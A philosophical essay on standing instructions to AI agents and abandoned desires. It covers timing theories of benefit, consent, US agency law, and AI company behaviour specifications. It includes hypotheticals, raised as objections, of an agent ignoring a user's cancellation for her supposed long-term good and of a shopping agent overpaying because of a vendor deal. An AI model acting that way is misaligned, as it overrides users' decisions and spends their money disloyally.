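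The philosopher H. E. Baber holds the time-of-object view, on which people benefit when the thing they desired happens, so she also places Rosa's benefit in July. Her view differs from Lin's on desires about the past. In Choo's example, Helen wishes at fifty that she had sung well at university. On Baber's view, Helen would have benefited at university, even though she didn't care then how she sang. The view also allows people to benefit before they are born or after they die, which Choo says Baber accepts. *Past Desires and Well-being*, a talk listed as the University of Oxford's, describes Baber as counting past desires that were not conditional on the person still having them, and sets out to show that desire theorists must reject counting even those.

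Both July views imply that Rosa benefits when the place means nothing to her, which is the result Dorsey set out to avoid. Purves tries to avoid it with the fusion view, on which Rosa benefits at the time made up of the spring and July together, but not in either alone. He points out that many events occupy interrupted stretches of time, such as a football match with a break between its halves.

Purves thinks this satisfies Dorsey's requirement, since the combined time includes both the desire and its object. Choo disagrees, arguing that someone who enjoyed only the first half of a match did not enjoy herself over both halves. Likewise, Rosa wanted the place only in the spring, so she did not want it over the spring and July combined. If wanting it in the spring were enough to say that she wanted it over the combined time, her indifference in July should be enough to say that she didn't.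 Choo is also puzzled that the benefit has no parts. Just as some of the class takes place on Monday and some on Friday, one would expect some of the benefit to fall in the spring and some in July.

The philosopher Harry Silverstein denies that it makes sense to ask when something is good for a person, so he does not have to choose among these dates. This position, atemporalism, applies to every benefit, including lessons that Rosa enjoyed while she wanted them. Choo sets it aside because people routinely ask how someone's week went, and social scientists track well-being over time.

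Dorsey's view seems the most defensible of those on which Rosa benefits, because it is the only one on which she benefits while she still cares about what she gets. But it implies that she benefits before she gets it.

### A whim and a ten-year aim

Rosa might have asked for the placement after watching a film set in Kyoto and lost interest by the next morning. Or she might have spent ten years wanting to live in Japan before losing interest. Her instruction could be identical in both cases, yet few people who think an abandoned desire counts at all would give the two desires equal weight.

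The simplest form of concurrentism cannot give a long-held desire any extra weight. What counts is the strength of the desire when its object arrives, so a whim of strength 9 fulfilled the same evening does more good than a ten-year aim that stands at 5 on the day it comes true. Stability-adjusted theories use the desire's average strength over the time the person had it, and give it more weight the longer it lasted. One way to write this is

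*B* = *S*<sub>avg</sub> × *f*(*L*)

where *S*<sub>avg</sub> is the average strength, *L* is how long the desire lasted, and *f* rises with *L* but more and more slowly. If *f* is 1 for an evening and 4 for ten years, the whim is worth 9 and the aim 20. The slowing matters. If every evening counted in full, ten years would contain about 3,650 of them, and the aim would be worth some two thousand times as much as the whim.

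Averaging also reduces the effect of fading interest. If Rosa's desire had a strength of 8 from January to April and 3 in May, its average strength is 7 whether the place arrives in May or July. Forrester's formula, which uses only the strength when the place arrives, gives 3 in May and 0 in July.

A stability-adjusted theory doesn't by itself show that Rosa benefits, though. A theorist can combine it with the requirement that a desire and its object overlap in time, and then the July placement doesn't benefit her, however long she wanted it. Without that requirement, the theory determines how much an abandoned desire counts but not when the benefit occurs.

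On Dorsey's view, long-held desires matter more, because someone who holds a desire for ten years has ten years in which to benefit. This creates a problem when desires go unfulfilled. Dorsey considers a man of thirty who wants never to get Alzheimer's disease. In one life the disease begins at fifty, and in another at seventy-nine. In both, he loses the desire when the disease begins and dies at eighty. With the later onset he has a frustrated desire for twenty-nine more years, so the view seems to imply that falling ill at fifty would be better for him.

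Dorsey answers that someone who fears the disease would normally also want any illness to be short, and that the disease would frustrate many of his other desires while he had it, so early onset is worse overall. Dorsey finds it plausible that, without these other desires, frustrating the longer-held desire would be the greater loss.

If a desire counts for more the longer it lasts, then, oddly, an agent that takes six months to secure the place does Rosa more good than one that takes a week, provided she goes on wanting it. A defender can reply that she probably also wants to go soon, and that the delay frustrates this second desire. The time an instruction stays in force also doesn't show how long the user held the desire behind it, since a user can give an instruction in one evening's enthusiasm and leave it in force for ten years.

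### If Rosa cancels

Suppose that in June Rosa tells the agent to withdraw the application because she would slightly rather stay at home. On Dorsey's view, completing the application would still fulfil the strong desire she had for months, while frustrating her weak desire to stay at home. An agent that aimed only to do her the most good over her whole life would therefore have reason to ignore her message. Hardly anyone would want such an agent, so the example looks like a reason to reject the view.

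Philosophers raised versions of this objection before such agents existed. Sarch discusses a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed. If old desires count in full, years of not wanting a priest may outweigh the request. Heathwood complains that counting desires a person lost long ago can make a desire theory "as paternalistic as any objective list theory". Krister Bykvist thinks we should respect the autonomy of a person as they are at each time.

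Having the agent weigh Rosa's present aversion doesn't solve the problem, because her aversion is slight. The same approach works for the Everest climber if his dislike is strong enough. Discounting old desires helps only up to a point. Sarch observes that one can construct a similar problem case for any discount rate. A desire that was strong enough, or lasted long enough, would still outweigh the cancellation.

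Dorsey gives the example of playing the organ. Yesterday he strongly wanted to play today, but today he would slightly rather not. He finds it very hard to deny that he has more reason not to play. The objector concludes that playing today cannot benefit him yesterday. Dorsey says we could instead give up the assumption that people have reason to maximise the good in their whole lives, including the past. Perhaps they have reason to seek only present and future benefits.

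He supports this by imagining that he has a joke book and a time machine. He could read the book tomorrow and laugh, or send it back to himself at twelve, when he would have laughed harder. If we think people should care more about their future than their past, he should keep the book, even though sending it back would put more pleasure into his life. He argues that nobody would reject hedonism because of this, so the organ example is no reason to reject the time-of-desire view. He takes no position on whether people should favour the future. Sarch makes the compatible point that we care more about our present selves because we experience them more vividly, and that this doesn't show that favouring them puts more well-being into our lives.

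Dorsey extends the reply to people acting for someone else's good, so it would cover an agent too. But if benefits to Rosa's past self give the agent no reason to continue after she cancels, they also give it no reason to continue when she says nothing, which a defender of finishing her task might not want to accept. The July placement could be good for her as she was in January and still not be worth pursuing in July. The benefit would have given the agent a reason to act only in January, when it was still present. The agent could then, for instance, have made arrangements that would go through whatever she later wanted.

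A defender who wants past benefits to count can separate the question of whether finishing a task would benefit the user from whether the agent has permission to finish it. When Rosa cancels, she withdraws the agent's authority, and it must stop even if finishing would be good for her. Authority also limits what an agent may do for her present good, as with the pottery class she never asked for, so this rule isn't invented just to rescue the theory. If Rosa says nothing, she hasn't withdrawn her permission in this way, and a benefit to her earlier self could count in favour of finishing the application.

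The table assumes that from January to May, Rosa wanted the place whether or not she would still want it later. It also assumes that she gets it and goes in July, and that by then she is indifferent.

| View | Does getting the place benefit her in itself? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrentism, with or without Forrester's awareness requirement | No | Never |
| No-future time-of-desire view | No | Never |
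| Time-of-desire view | Yes | January to May |
| Later-time view | Yes | From July, while she has the place |
| Time-of-object view | Yes | From July, while she has the place |
| Fusion view | Yes | In the spring and July taken together, but in neither alone |
| Concurrentism lite | Yes | At no particular time |
| Atemporalism combined with a desire theory | Yes | At no time, like every other benefit |
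| Stability-adjusted theory that requires overlap | No | Never |
| Stability-adjusted theory that does not | Yes, more so the stronger and longer-lasting her desire was | The theory leaves this open |
| Velleman's life-story account | Perhaps, if it redeems her earlier efforts | Over her life as a whole, not day to day |
| Heathwood's later, belief-based theory | No, though expecting the place could have | In the spring, if she expected it |
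| Bradley's enjoyment view | No, though enjoying Japan would | While she enjoys it |

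## The view that an instruction holds until the user withdraws it

Someone who thinks Rosa's old desires still count needs the idea of permission to explain why the agent must stop when she cancels. Others would start from permission and say that an agent deciding in July whether to renew the Japanese course should consider what Rosa has permitted, not what would benefit her. She ordered the renewals in January and has not canceled them, so on this view the agent may pay.

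Instructions meant to help other people make this view attractive. Suppose Rosa also told the agent to send 20 dollars a month to a food bank. The agent is allowed to send the money because it is hers and she told it to, and it would be odd for the agent to check first whether the donation was good for her. A desire theorist can say that she does benefit, because she wants the food bank to have the money, but that benefit isn't why the agent is allowed to send it.

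### Following instructions and judging what is good

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for putting instructions first. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave, and it centers on a chain of command that ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules override instructions from developers who build on its models, and those developers' instructions override instructions from users. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one it wants models to pursue on their own. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result.

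One reason for this view is autonomy. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Rosa's course concerns only her own good, but the same argument applies. A model that stopped her lessons for her own good would be applying somebody's theory of well-being to her, and philosophers disagree about what the right theory implies in her case.

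Another reason is predictability. OpenAI wants people to be able to anticipate what a model will do, and it wants some defaults, such as truthfulness, to change only when a user explicitly asks. Standing instructions depend on similar reliability. Someone who spends two months in hospital needs her agent to keep paying the rent even though she sends it no messages. If the agent could treat her silence as a withdrawal, she would have to keep confirming the instruction, which would defeat its purpose. OpenAI adds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. An agent that sees a month of unopened lessons may not know whether Rosa has given up Japanese or is ill.

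The argument from autonomy is weaker than it looks when the user has changed their mind. It shows that the agent should not overrule Rosa, but an agent that stops paying in July for a course she no longer wants isn't overruling her current wishes. A defender can reply that the order remains under her control because she can cancel it at any time. That is a good reply if she remembers the order, but being free to cancel is of little use to her if she has forgotten it.

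The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* directs a model to respect an instruction's intent as well as its wording. An instruction no longer applies if the model suspects that the instruction is mistaken, or if a later message from the same level of authority contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. When the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, while considering cues such as how much time has passed.

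OpenAI wrote that guidance for conversations, where the model has a later message to interpret. Rosa sends no later message, so nothing supersedes her January order, and it stands unless the agent has another reason to suspect a mistake. But if elapsed time is a relevant cue, six months of silence could reasonably count for more than six minutes.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. Its summary explains genuine helpfulness as benefiting the people Claude works with. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", although the emphasis on benefit, taken alone, might seem to invite Claude to judge what is good for Rosa.

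Under the constitution, Claude also considers both "immediate desires and final goals", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*. In January, Rosa's immediate desire was to have the course paid for, and her final goal was to learn Japanese. An agent that considers her final goal has a reason to hesitate once it learns that she no longer has that goal. That reason comes from what Rosa wants, so the agent doesn't need a theory of what is good for her.

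Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, though it accepts that they make a model more predictable and easier to test. OpenAI gives predictability more weight. The two approaches may lead to similar behaviour in practice, since both companies want a model to consider an instruction's purpose when interpreting it. Both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. An agent that considers the purpose of the January order still has to know whether the order gives it permission after Rosa has privately changed her mind.

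### Whether a private change of mind withdraws permission

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. The legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold that it is a state of mind, and that words and signatures are only evidence of it. For Hurd, consenting to an act means intending that the other person do it. For Alexander, it means giving up one's objection to the act. Tom Dougherty argues that consent has to be communicated.

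Suppose your neighbour has privately decided that you may borrow her car whenever you like, and you take it without knowing this. If consent is a state of mind, you had her permission, though you still behaved badly. If consent has to be communicated, you took the car without permission. The communicative view fits how people use permission to agree on what each may do, which a private decision cannot achieve. The state-of-mind view fits the idea that what matters is what the owner is willing to accept.

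Even if consent is a state of mind, Rosa can lose interest in Japan without withdrawing her consent to what the agent is doing, so her permission need not lapse in June. Wanting something and being willing to let someone do it are different attitudes. A father, for example, can lend his son the car while wishing he would take the bus.

Whether she still consents then depends largely on how she abandoned the goal. If she has decided to cancel the course and keeps putting it off, she no longer consents. If she remembers the order and doesn't mind it continuing, she still consents. If she has forgotten it, the two versions of the view seem to differ. It is hard to intend something one has forgotten, so her consent has probably lapsed on Hurd's account. It may continue on Alexander's, since she gave up her objection in January and has never renewed it.

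On the communicative view, none of this affects the agent's permission while Rosa keeps it to herself. She gave the order openly, and it holds until she openly withdraws it. She doesn't have to say "cancel" to do that. Telling the agent to sell her Japanese textbooks and free up her study evenings might be enough.

Neither view implies that the agent is to blame for missing a change it could not have detected. Someone who thinks consent is a state of mind can say that the agent paid without permission but had a good excuse. The views differ on whether Rosa has a complaint about the 40 dollars. If her consent had ended, the agent spent her money without permission, and she might fairly ask for it back. If her consent was still in force, she authorised the payment and bears the loss.

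The communicative view is the better one when Rosa has put off cancelling. Only she knew that she had changed her mind, and a short message would have stopped the payments. It is less convincing when she has forgotten the order, because people cannot withdraw instructions they don't remember giving.

The view is also hard to defend when an agent knows more than its user has told it. Suppose the agent manages Rosa's email and reads a message in which she tells a friend that she is finished with Japanese and keeps meaning to cancel the course. She hasn't told the agent, so on a strict version of the view it still has her permission to pay. Few people would accept that excuse from a human assistant who had read the same message.

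### The rule in American agency law

American courts have long used the law of agency to decide what people may do on someone else's instructions. In this law, a principal is someone who agrees that another person, the agent, will act on their behalf and under their control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main rules in numbered sections. A restatement summarizes law that courts have developed. It isn't a statute, but judges often rely on it. These rules were written for people, so it helps to imagine for now that Rosa gave her two orders to a human assistant.

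Under section 2.01, the assistant has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that Rosa wishes him to act that way. His belief must accord with what she has conveyed to him. A reasonable belief in January therefore doesn't authorize a payment in July unless he still reasonably holds it on the day he pays.

Under Section 2.02, as Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) explains, the agent's authority covers what the principal designated or implied, together with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Its extent depends on how the agent reasonably understands those instructions and objectives when deciding how to act. A driver sent across the country with a package may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. But an agent hired by a collector to buy first editions can't also give up the collector's right to take an unrelated dispute with the seller to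 court.

Rosa designated the course renewals herself, but she never mentioned many of the tasks involved in the placement, such as chasing references or paying an application fee. The assistant may do those tasks only because they help achieve her objective, so he may no longer do them if he learns that she has dropped it.

Section 2.02, however, depends partly on the past, because it measures the assistant's understanding of Rosa's objectives against what she conveyed and the circumstances in which she engaged him, which in her case means January. Section 3.09 covers later changes. Under it, authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". Section 3.06 lists this among the ways authority can end, separately from revocation by the principal.

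The assistant who reads Rosa's email to her friend therefore loses his authority to renew the course, even though she never told him to stop. He can't keep it by ignoring the email or persuading himself that she didn't mean it, because his authority depends on what he should reasonably conclude from what she wrote.

A private change of mind does not end the agent's authority. Under section 3.10, even an explicit revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, and section 3.07 applies the same rule to the principal's death. If Rosa has lost interest but the assistant has seen no sign of it, he still has authority in July. Under this middle rule, an order that has not been revoked stays in force only while the agent lacks good evidence that the principal would no longer agree to it.

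The table compares the rule with the two accounts of consent, applied to the July renewal.

| Situation in July | Consent as a state of mind | Consent as communication | Agency law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa has decided to cancel, and the assistant has no sign of it | No permission | Permission | Authority |
| Rosa has decided to cancel, and the assistant reads this in her email to a friend | No permission | Permission | No authority |
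| Rosa still wants the course, but the assistant has strong and misleading evidence that she would refuse | Permission | Permission | No authority |
| Rosa has sent a cancellation that the assistant has not received | No permission | Depends on whether a message must arrive to count | Authority |

The legal rule can go wrong when the evidence is misleading. If Rosa was joking in her email, the assistant would lose his authority and she would lose lessons she wanted. He could usually prevent this by asking her.

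Section 3.09 also depends on what Rosa would agree to, not just what she wants. If the assistant asked her in July, she would almost certainly refuse to spend another 40 dollars on the course, but she might accept a free place in the residence programme, since she wouldn't mind going. The assistant could therefore learn that she had abandoned the goal behind both orders and lose only his authority to spend more on the course. He might still have authority to accept the place, even if concurrentists are right that it would do her no good in itself.

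The evidence will often be weaker than an email. A month of missed lessons gives the assistant reason to wonder whether Rosa wants another renewal, but it probably doesn't show that she would refuse one. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and must sometimes ask for clarification. But questions take up the principal's time and make the agent less useful. In a doubtful case, then, the assistant may still have authority to renew but also have a duty to ask first. Whether an AI agent can notice such evidence is a separate empirical question.

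Agency law requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit (section 8.01) as well as to follow lawful instructions and stay within his authority (section 8.09). The duty of loyalty affects how he may interpret an unclear instruction. Kolt quotes the law professor Deborah DeMott, who served as Reporter for the Restatement and argues that an agent may not exploit gaps in the instructions to serve himself or a third party without the principal's consent. An assistant who earned a commission on each renewal could not use an ambiguity in Rosa's order to keep the payments going.

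DeMott also treats the principal's control as fundamental to agency, and instructions as central to that control. This helps explain why agency is a weak way for people to bind their future selves. To stay in control, Rosa must be able to change in June the instructions she gave in January. Under section 3.10, she can revoke the assistant's authority whatever they agreed earlier. Even if she had made him promise in January to ignore any later cancellation, her cancellation in June would end his authority, though she might owe him something for breaking their agreement.

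The exceptions protect other people. For example, a borrower may give a lender a power over property as security for a debt, and generally can't take it back while the debt is outstanding. Such exceptions don't help someone who wants to hold her later self to a plan for her own sake. Even if Rosa had worded her order to survive a change of heart, the wording would help show what she wanted in January but wouldn't give the assistant power to resist her in June.

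### Applying the rule to software

Rosa's actual agent is a program, and Kolt finds an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law. He quotes the American Law Institute's comment that, at present, computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If so, the program is legally more like a timer than an assistant. The July renewal may then count as Rosa's own act, and section 3.09 would not apply, no matter how much evidence the program had that she had changed her mind. Her order could last until she withdrew it, a result closer to the strict communicative view than to the rule for human assistants.

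The position may not last. Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances, and that the American Law Institute cited only one article in support. Scholars including Samir Chopra and Laurence White challenge the position. Anthony Bellia, by contrast, argues that treating programs as agents with actual authority would make the relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Kolt suggests a possible compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman sees a difficulty there, because agency law presumes that the agent itself bears some responsibility, and the most autonomous systems raise the hardest questions of liability.

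Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a human agent who has permission to spend up to 100 dollars on a delivery and spends 150. If the overspend was beyond his authority, he has to pay the extra 50 himself. A program has no money of its own, and penalties don't deter it. If the program renewed the course after it should have stopped, Rosa, the language school or the company that runs the agent would have to cover the 40 dollars.

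The school would have a good argument for keeping the money. Under section 3.11, an agent who has lost actual authority can retain apparent authority as long as an outsider can reasonably believe he is still acting for the principal. After six ordinary payments, the school would have no reason to doubt the seventh. So even if her assistant were human, Rosa might have to honour the renewal and seek repayment from him.

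It is also unclear how to apply a test of reasonable belief to software. Kolt observes that nobody has a settled way yet to determine what an AI agent knows or should know. Section 3.09 avoids part of the problem because it depends on what an agent should conclude, whatever it believes. A developer could give the program's records to a careful person and ask whether that person would have kept paying. But a program may have access to ten years of Rosa's email, far more than a human assistant could read. The developer would still have to decide whether the program had notice of a message it could have found but never opened.

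In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose treating agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and argue against applying it directly to software. Developers would look for engineering methods that meet the specification. A developer could then adopt the rule in section 3.09 without deciding whether a program can be a legal agent. The program would treat an old instruction as valid by default and stop relying on it when there was good evidence that the user would no longer agree.

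Loyalty would need separate attention, because Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of an agent's fiduciary duties. In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. Stale instructions create a similar conflict, since a company that earns a fee on every renewal has little reason to make its agent good at noticing when users have lost interest.

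Some scholars would change the law instead. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews proposals that include amending agency law to recognise computer programs as agents. It also describes O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to design AI agents that follow the law and to regard them as "legal actors", which can have duties without being legal persons. If lawmakers gave such actors the duties of a human agent, Rosa's program would have to stop the renewals once it had read her email to her friend. If it didn't, someone would still have to be held responsible for the 40 dollars.

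## Whether the instruction depended on the goal lasting

Dorsey and the others who think the July placement benefits Rosa have to assume that in January she wanted a place in Japan whether or not she would still care about it when it came. If she wanted to go only provided she still felt like it, the agent has nothing left to fulfil in July. Her order would be worded the same either way, because "get me a place on the programme" leaves out the conditions under which she would want one.

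A user may want a standing instruction to last only as long as the goal behind it, or to continue after that goal changes. Someone who orders a weekly box of vegetables probably wants it only for as long as she enjoys cooking them. A man who sets up monthly payments for his wife's care may want them to continue even if his feelings for her change. A man who tells an agent to block gambling sites expects to want those sites later and wants the agent to refuse him when he does.

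### Goals that lapse with the desire

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls some desires "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". For example, a woman may want in the afternoon to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Parfit thinks she can obviously ignore such a desire once it has gone. When people want something for the satisfaction it will bring, he expects the desire will often be conditional, because getting the thing won't satisfy them once they no longer want it.

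The timing theories all imply that a conditional desire brings no benefit if its condition has failed. Each theory gives a time at which someone benefits from a satisfied desire, and this desire is not satisfied. There is therefore no benefit to place in January, as the time-of-desire theorist would, or in July, as the later-time theorist would.

Rosa hasn't lost anything either. Her desire was conditional on her interest lasting, so once her interest fades, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated, just as nobody wins or loses a bet on a cancelled horse race. It would be different if she had wanted both to live in Japan and to still love the country when she got there. Fading interest would then frustrate her desire, but the agent couldn't fix that by securing the place.

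Parfit suggests finding out which kind of desire someone has by asking whether they want the thing even if they later stop wanting it. In January Rosa would probably have said no, since she wanted to live in Japan because she expected to love it. If so, the philosophers who disagree about the timing of benefits would not disagree about her case. The same is true of many things people ask agents to buy or book because they expect to use or enjoy them. But some people would have no answer to the question. Rosa may never have thought about losing interest, and it is hard to imagine losing an enthusiasm while still feeling it.

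Choo considers this possibility as an objection to his own argument from Gary's posting to Japan. If Gary's desire was conditional, the views that still count old desires also imply that the posting did him no good. Choo admits that some of these views would then be "on par" with his own in explaining the cases of Gary and Helen.

Choo replies with a dilemma. If every desire about the future is conditional on the desire lasting, then nobody benefits from getting something after they have stopped wanting it, as his no-future view implies. If some desires about the future are unconditional, then we can stipulate that Gary's was one of them, and Choo finds that Gary still does not seem to benefit.

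If every such desire is conditional, the verdict on Rosa is secure, but Choo is wrong to count this as an advantage for his theory. The time-of-desire view would give the same verdicts as his in every case, because nobody would ever satisfy a desire they had lost. It is also doubtful that every such desire is conditional. As Parfit points out, people who believe that death is the end still want things to happen after they die, and they can't want these things only on condition that they will still want them then.

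The dilemma therefore depends on the version of Gary whose wish is unconditional, and intuitions about him are less reliable. Few people want to live in a country even if they will no longer care about it when they arrive, so a reader told that Gary does may still picture an ordinary young man who would have said "only if I still want to". Suppose instead that Gary's grandmother came from Osaka, and at twenty-one he wants to live there for a while at some point, however he comes to feel about it. If his company sends him to Osaka at thirty, it is less obvious that fulfilling his old wish does nothing for him. Choo's two principles still rule out a benefit, but the example no longer gives them much independent support.

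### Goals the user wants regardless

Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade. He wants her to succeed even if that happens after he has stopped thinking about her.

Choo gives the example of an unconditional desire to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he wants to then. Suppose a husband with this desire tells an agent to pay 300 dollars a month towards his wife's care, and years later he no longer cares what happens to her. On concurrentism and the no-future view, the later payments do him no good. On the time-of-desire view, they were good for him in the years when he loved her, and on the later-time view, they are good for him now, when he is indifferent. But few people would need to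 settle which view is right before deciding whether the payments should continue, because he gave the order for his wife's sake and she still needs the care.

Desires about the user's own life are a better test of whether an old desire matters for the user's own good. From the age of seven until he was twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. If past desires count as much as present ones, he has a strong reason to write poems that he has no wish to write. He says that most of us would find this hard to believe.

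He also imagines a case much like a standing instruction, in which a man makes regular payments to a fund for preserving Venice. For fifty years the man's two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If he stopped paying, he could buy things he wants now, but he has only a few years left in which to want them. A theorist who gives more weight to strong and long-lasting desires may have to conclude that it would be irrational for him to stop, even though he doesn't want to pay and never will again.

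Parfit argues against the theory that each person has most reason to do what is best for themselves over their whole life. Its defenders can accept the conclusion about Venice or concede that it matters when a person has a desire. If they concede this, they need a new explanation of why people should give future desires the same weight as present ones.

This argument is about what the man has reason to do, and it doesn't show that the payments wouldn't benefit him. Someone could agree that he has no reason to keep paying and still hold, with Dorsey, that further payments would be good for him as he was when he cared about Venice. The philosopher Steven Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, also doubts that Parfit has shown that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.

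How the user lost the desire also matters. Suppose Rosa donates to a food bank, then stops caring about it because she comes to think it does more harm than good. Her old desire rested on a judgement she now rejects, and Parfit thinks it rational to ignore a desire in that situation, unless she regards the change in her values as a corruption. If she has instead become absorbed in something else, she may still believe that the food bank does good work. That belief gives her a reason to keep giving, whatever the donation does for her well-being. An agent that cancelled the donation because her enthusiasm had faded might be undoing something she would still defend.

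An unconditional desire does not make an order irrevocable. The husband can want his wife looked after no matter how he later feels, and still keep the power to cancel the payments.

### Orders meant to bind a later self

Some users want to give up the power to cancel an instruction. A saver might tell her agent to move 200 dollars into a savings account every payday and to refuse if she asks for the money back before December. A gambler might tell his agent to block betting sites and ignore any request to unblock them. Both give the order because they expect their resolve to weaken, so an agent that treated this weakening as a sign that the order was out of date would defeat its purpose.

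We can usually explain why these orders are good for people without counting past desires. The gambler wants to bet tonight, but he also wants to pay his rent next week and will still want to when it is due. A concurrentist can approve of the block because it frustrates one present desire but protects several others.

Parfit has a harder case, in which the later self has no such interest in the earlier plan. A young Russian socialist nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks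 her to let him revoke the document.

Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly believe that her husband cannot release her from the promise, but the usual reason, impaired judgement, doesn't apply. Addiction clouds the judgement of a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and then begs for one, whereas the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. According to Parfit, most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from their commitments to him, whatever those commitments say. In his example, if a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The wife can consider herself still bound only if she believes that she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists and so can't release her.

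This way of thinking would be a poor model for an agent, though it suits Parfit's theory of personal identity, in which the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves can vary in strength. Parfit says that the wife's belief partly reflects whom she loves, and an agent has no such bond with the user as she was last January. The saver who asks for her money in October also earned it and has to live on it. If the agent treated her as a stranger who had replaced its real client, it would be withholding her money for the sake of someone who no longer exists. American agency law also supports her claim, since a principal can revoke an agent's authority regardless of any earlier agreement between them.

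The agent has a better reason to hesitate over the gambler's request, because he may be asking under a compulsion he warned it about. But once the agent no longer doubts that he is thinking clearly, it should do what he asks.

### Advance directives and users who can still answer

Medical ethicists have debated at length how far people can bind their later selves. In an advance directive, a competent person sets out how doctors should treat them if they lose the capacity to decide. The standard example is Margo, a woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Sergeant (2024) writes in *The problem of value change* that she listened to the same songs again and again and could not remember her carers' names, yet the man who wrote about her called her "one of the happiest people" he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had asked not to have her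 life prolonged if she developed dementia, and that she now needs treatment for a curable illness.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues for following such directives. He thinks we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives by their own values. It can't be only because they know best what is good for them, since we let people smoke even when they think it is bad for them. Someone trying to shape her life by her own values will care how others treat her once she is demented, so her right to autonomy covers decisions she made in advance. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy.

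In his later book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin also separates "experiential" interests from "critical" ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. A child's interest in playing with dolls is experiential, so there is no point in serving it once she has outgrown them. A sailor's interest in preserving his wooden boat is critical, and other people can look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. This distinction resembles the one between conditional and unconditional desires. Dworkin thinks that Margo's wish to avoid the indignity of dementia was a critical interest, so her doctors can still satisfy it when she no longer understands it.

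In *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients* (1986), Rebecca Dresser had objected to this use of past preferences. She argues that people's interests can change so radically that, in some cases, one could say a different person exists by the time doctors have to decide. She wants doctors to consider the patient's present interests, because an old interest that went unfulfilled is unfortunate but can't be remedied. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser 1995), her reply to *Life's Dominion*, concludes that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy life.

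Dresser also doubts that people know what they are deciding about, noting in *Advance Care Planning* that they tend to overestimate how badly an illness will affect their well-being. One reply, in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, is that people constantly make decisions without knowing how things will turn out, and that Margo might have put her critical interests first even if she had known she would be happy.

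Dworkin's argument does not favor Rosa's January order over her indifference in June, though he may seem to differ from Dresser on this. He holds that a person's past decision stands only "provided he did not change his mind while he was still in charge", and Rosa changed hers while she was fully in charge of her life. His example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. If the man pleads for blood while competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If he pleads for it after an accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks they should refuse.

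The competent man's plea might prevail for either of two reasons. His document might have been only evidence of what he would want now, and the plea shows that the evidence was misleading. Or the document might have had authority of its own until he made a new decision, which his plea was. Dworkin chooses the second explanation, because the deranged man wants the blood just as much and his plea doesn't count.

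Rosa's case is harder to classify because she has not pleaded for anything. If her order is only evidence of what she wants, it no longer applies once the agent has good reason to think she has lost interest. But if it binds the agent until she makes a new decision, it may still do so in July, since gradually losing interest in Japan is hardly a decision.

On a similar question about dementia, the philosopher Karin Jongsma argues that patients lose their old values without choosing to, so their remaining values shouldn't take priority over the ones they expressed earlier. Sergeant replies that people owe most of their values to parents, schooling and chance, and that we respect those values because people affirm them.

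Sergeant imagines Carl, who watched his grandmother die of dementia and told his doctor that he would refuse life-extending care if he ever stopped recognising his family. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness. When someone reminds him of his instruction, he says that it no longer reflects what he cares about. Sergeant thinks the doctor should clearly respect Carl's current view, although Carl never chose to forget. By the same reasoning, Rosa's indifference counts even though she never decided to lose interest. But unlike Rosa, Carl was reminded of his instruction and had the chance to reject it.

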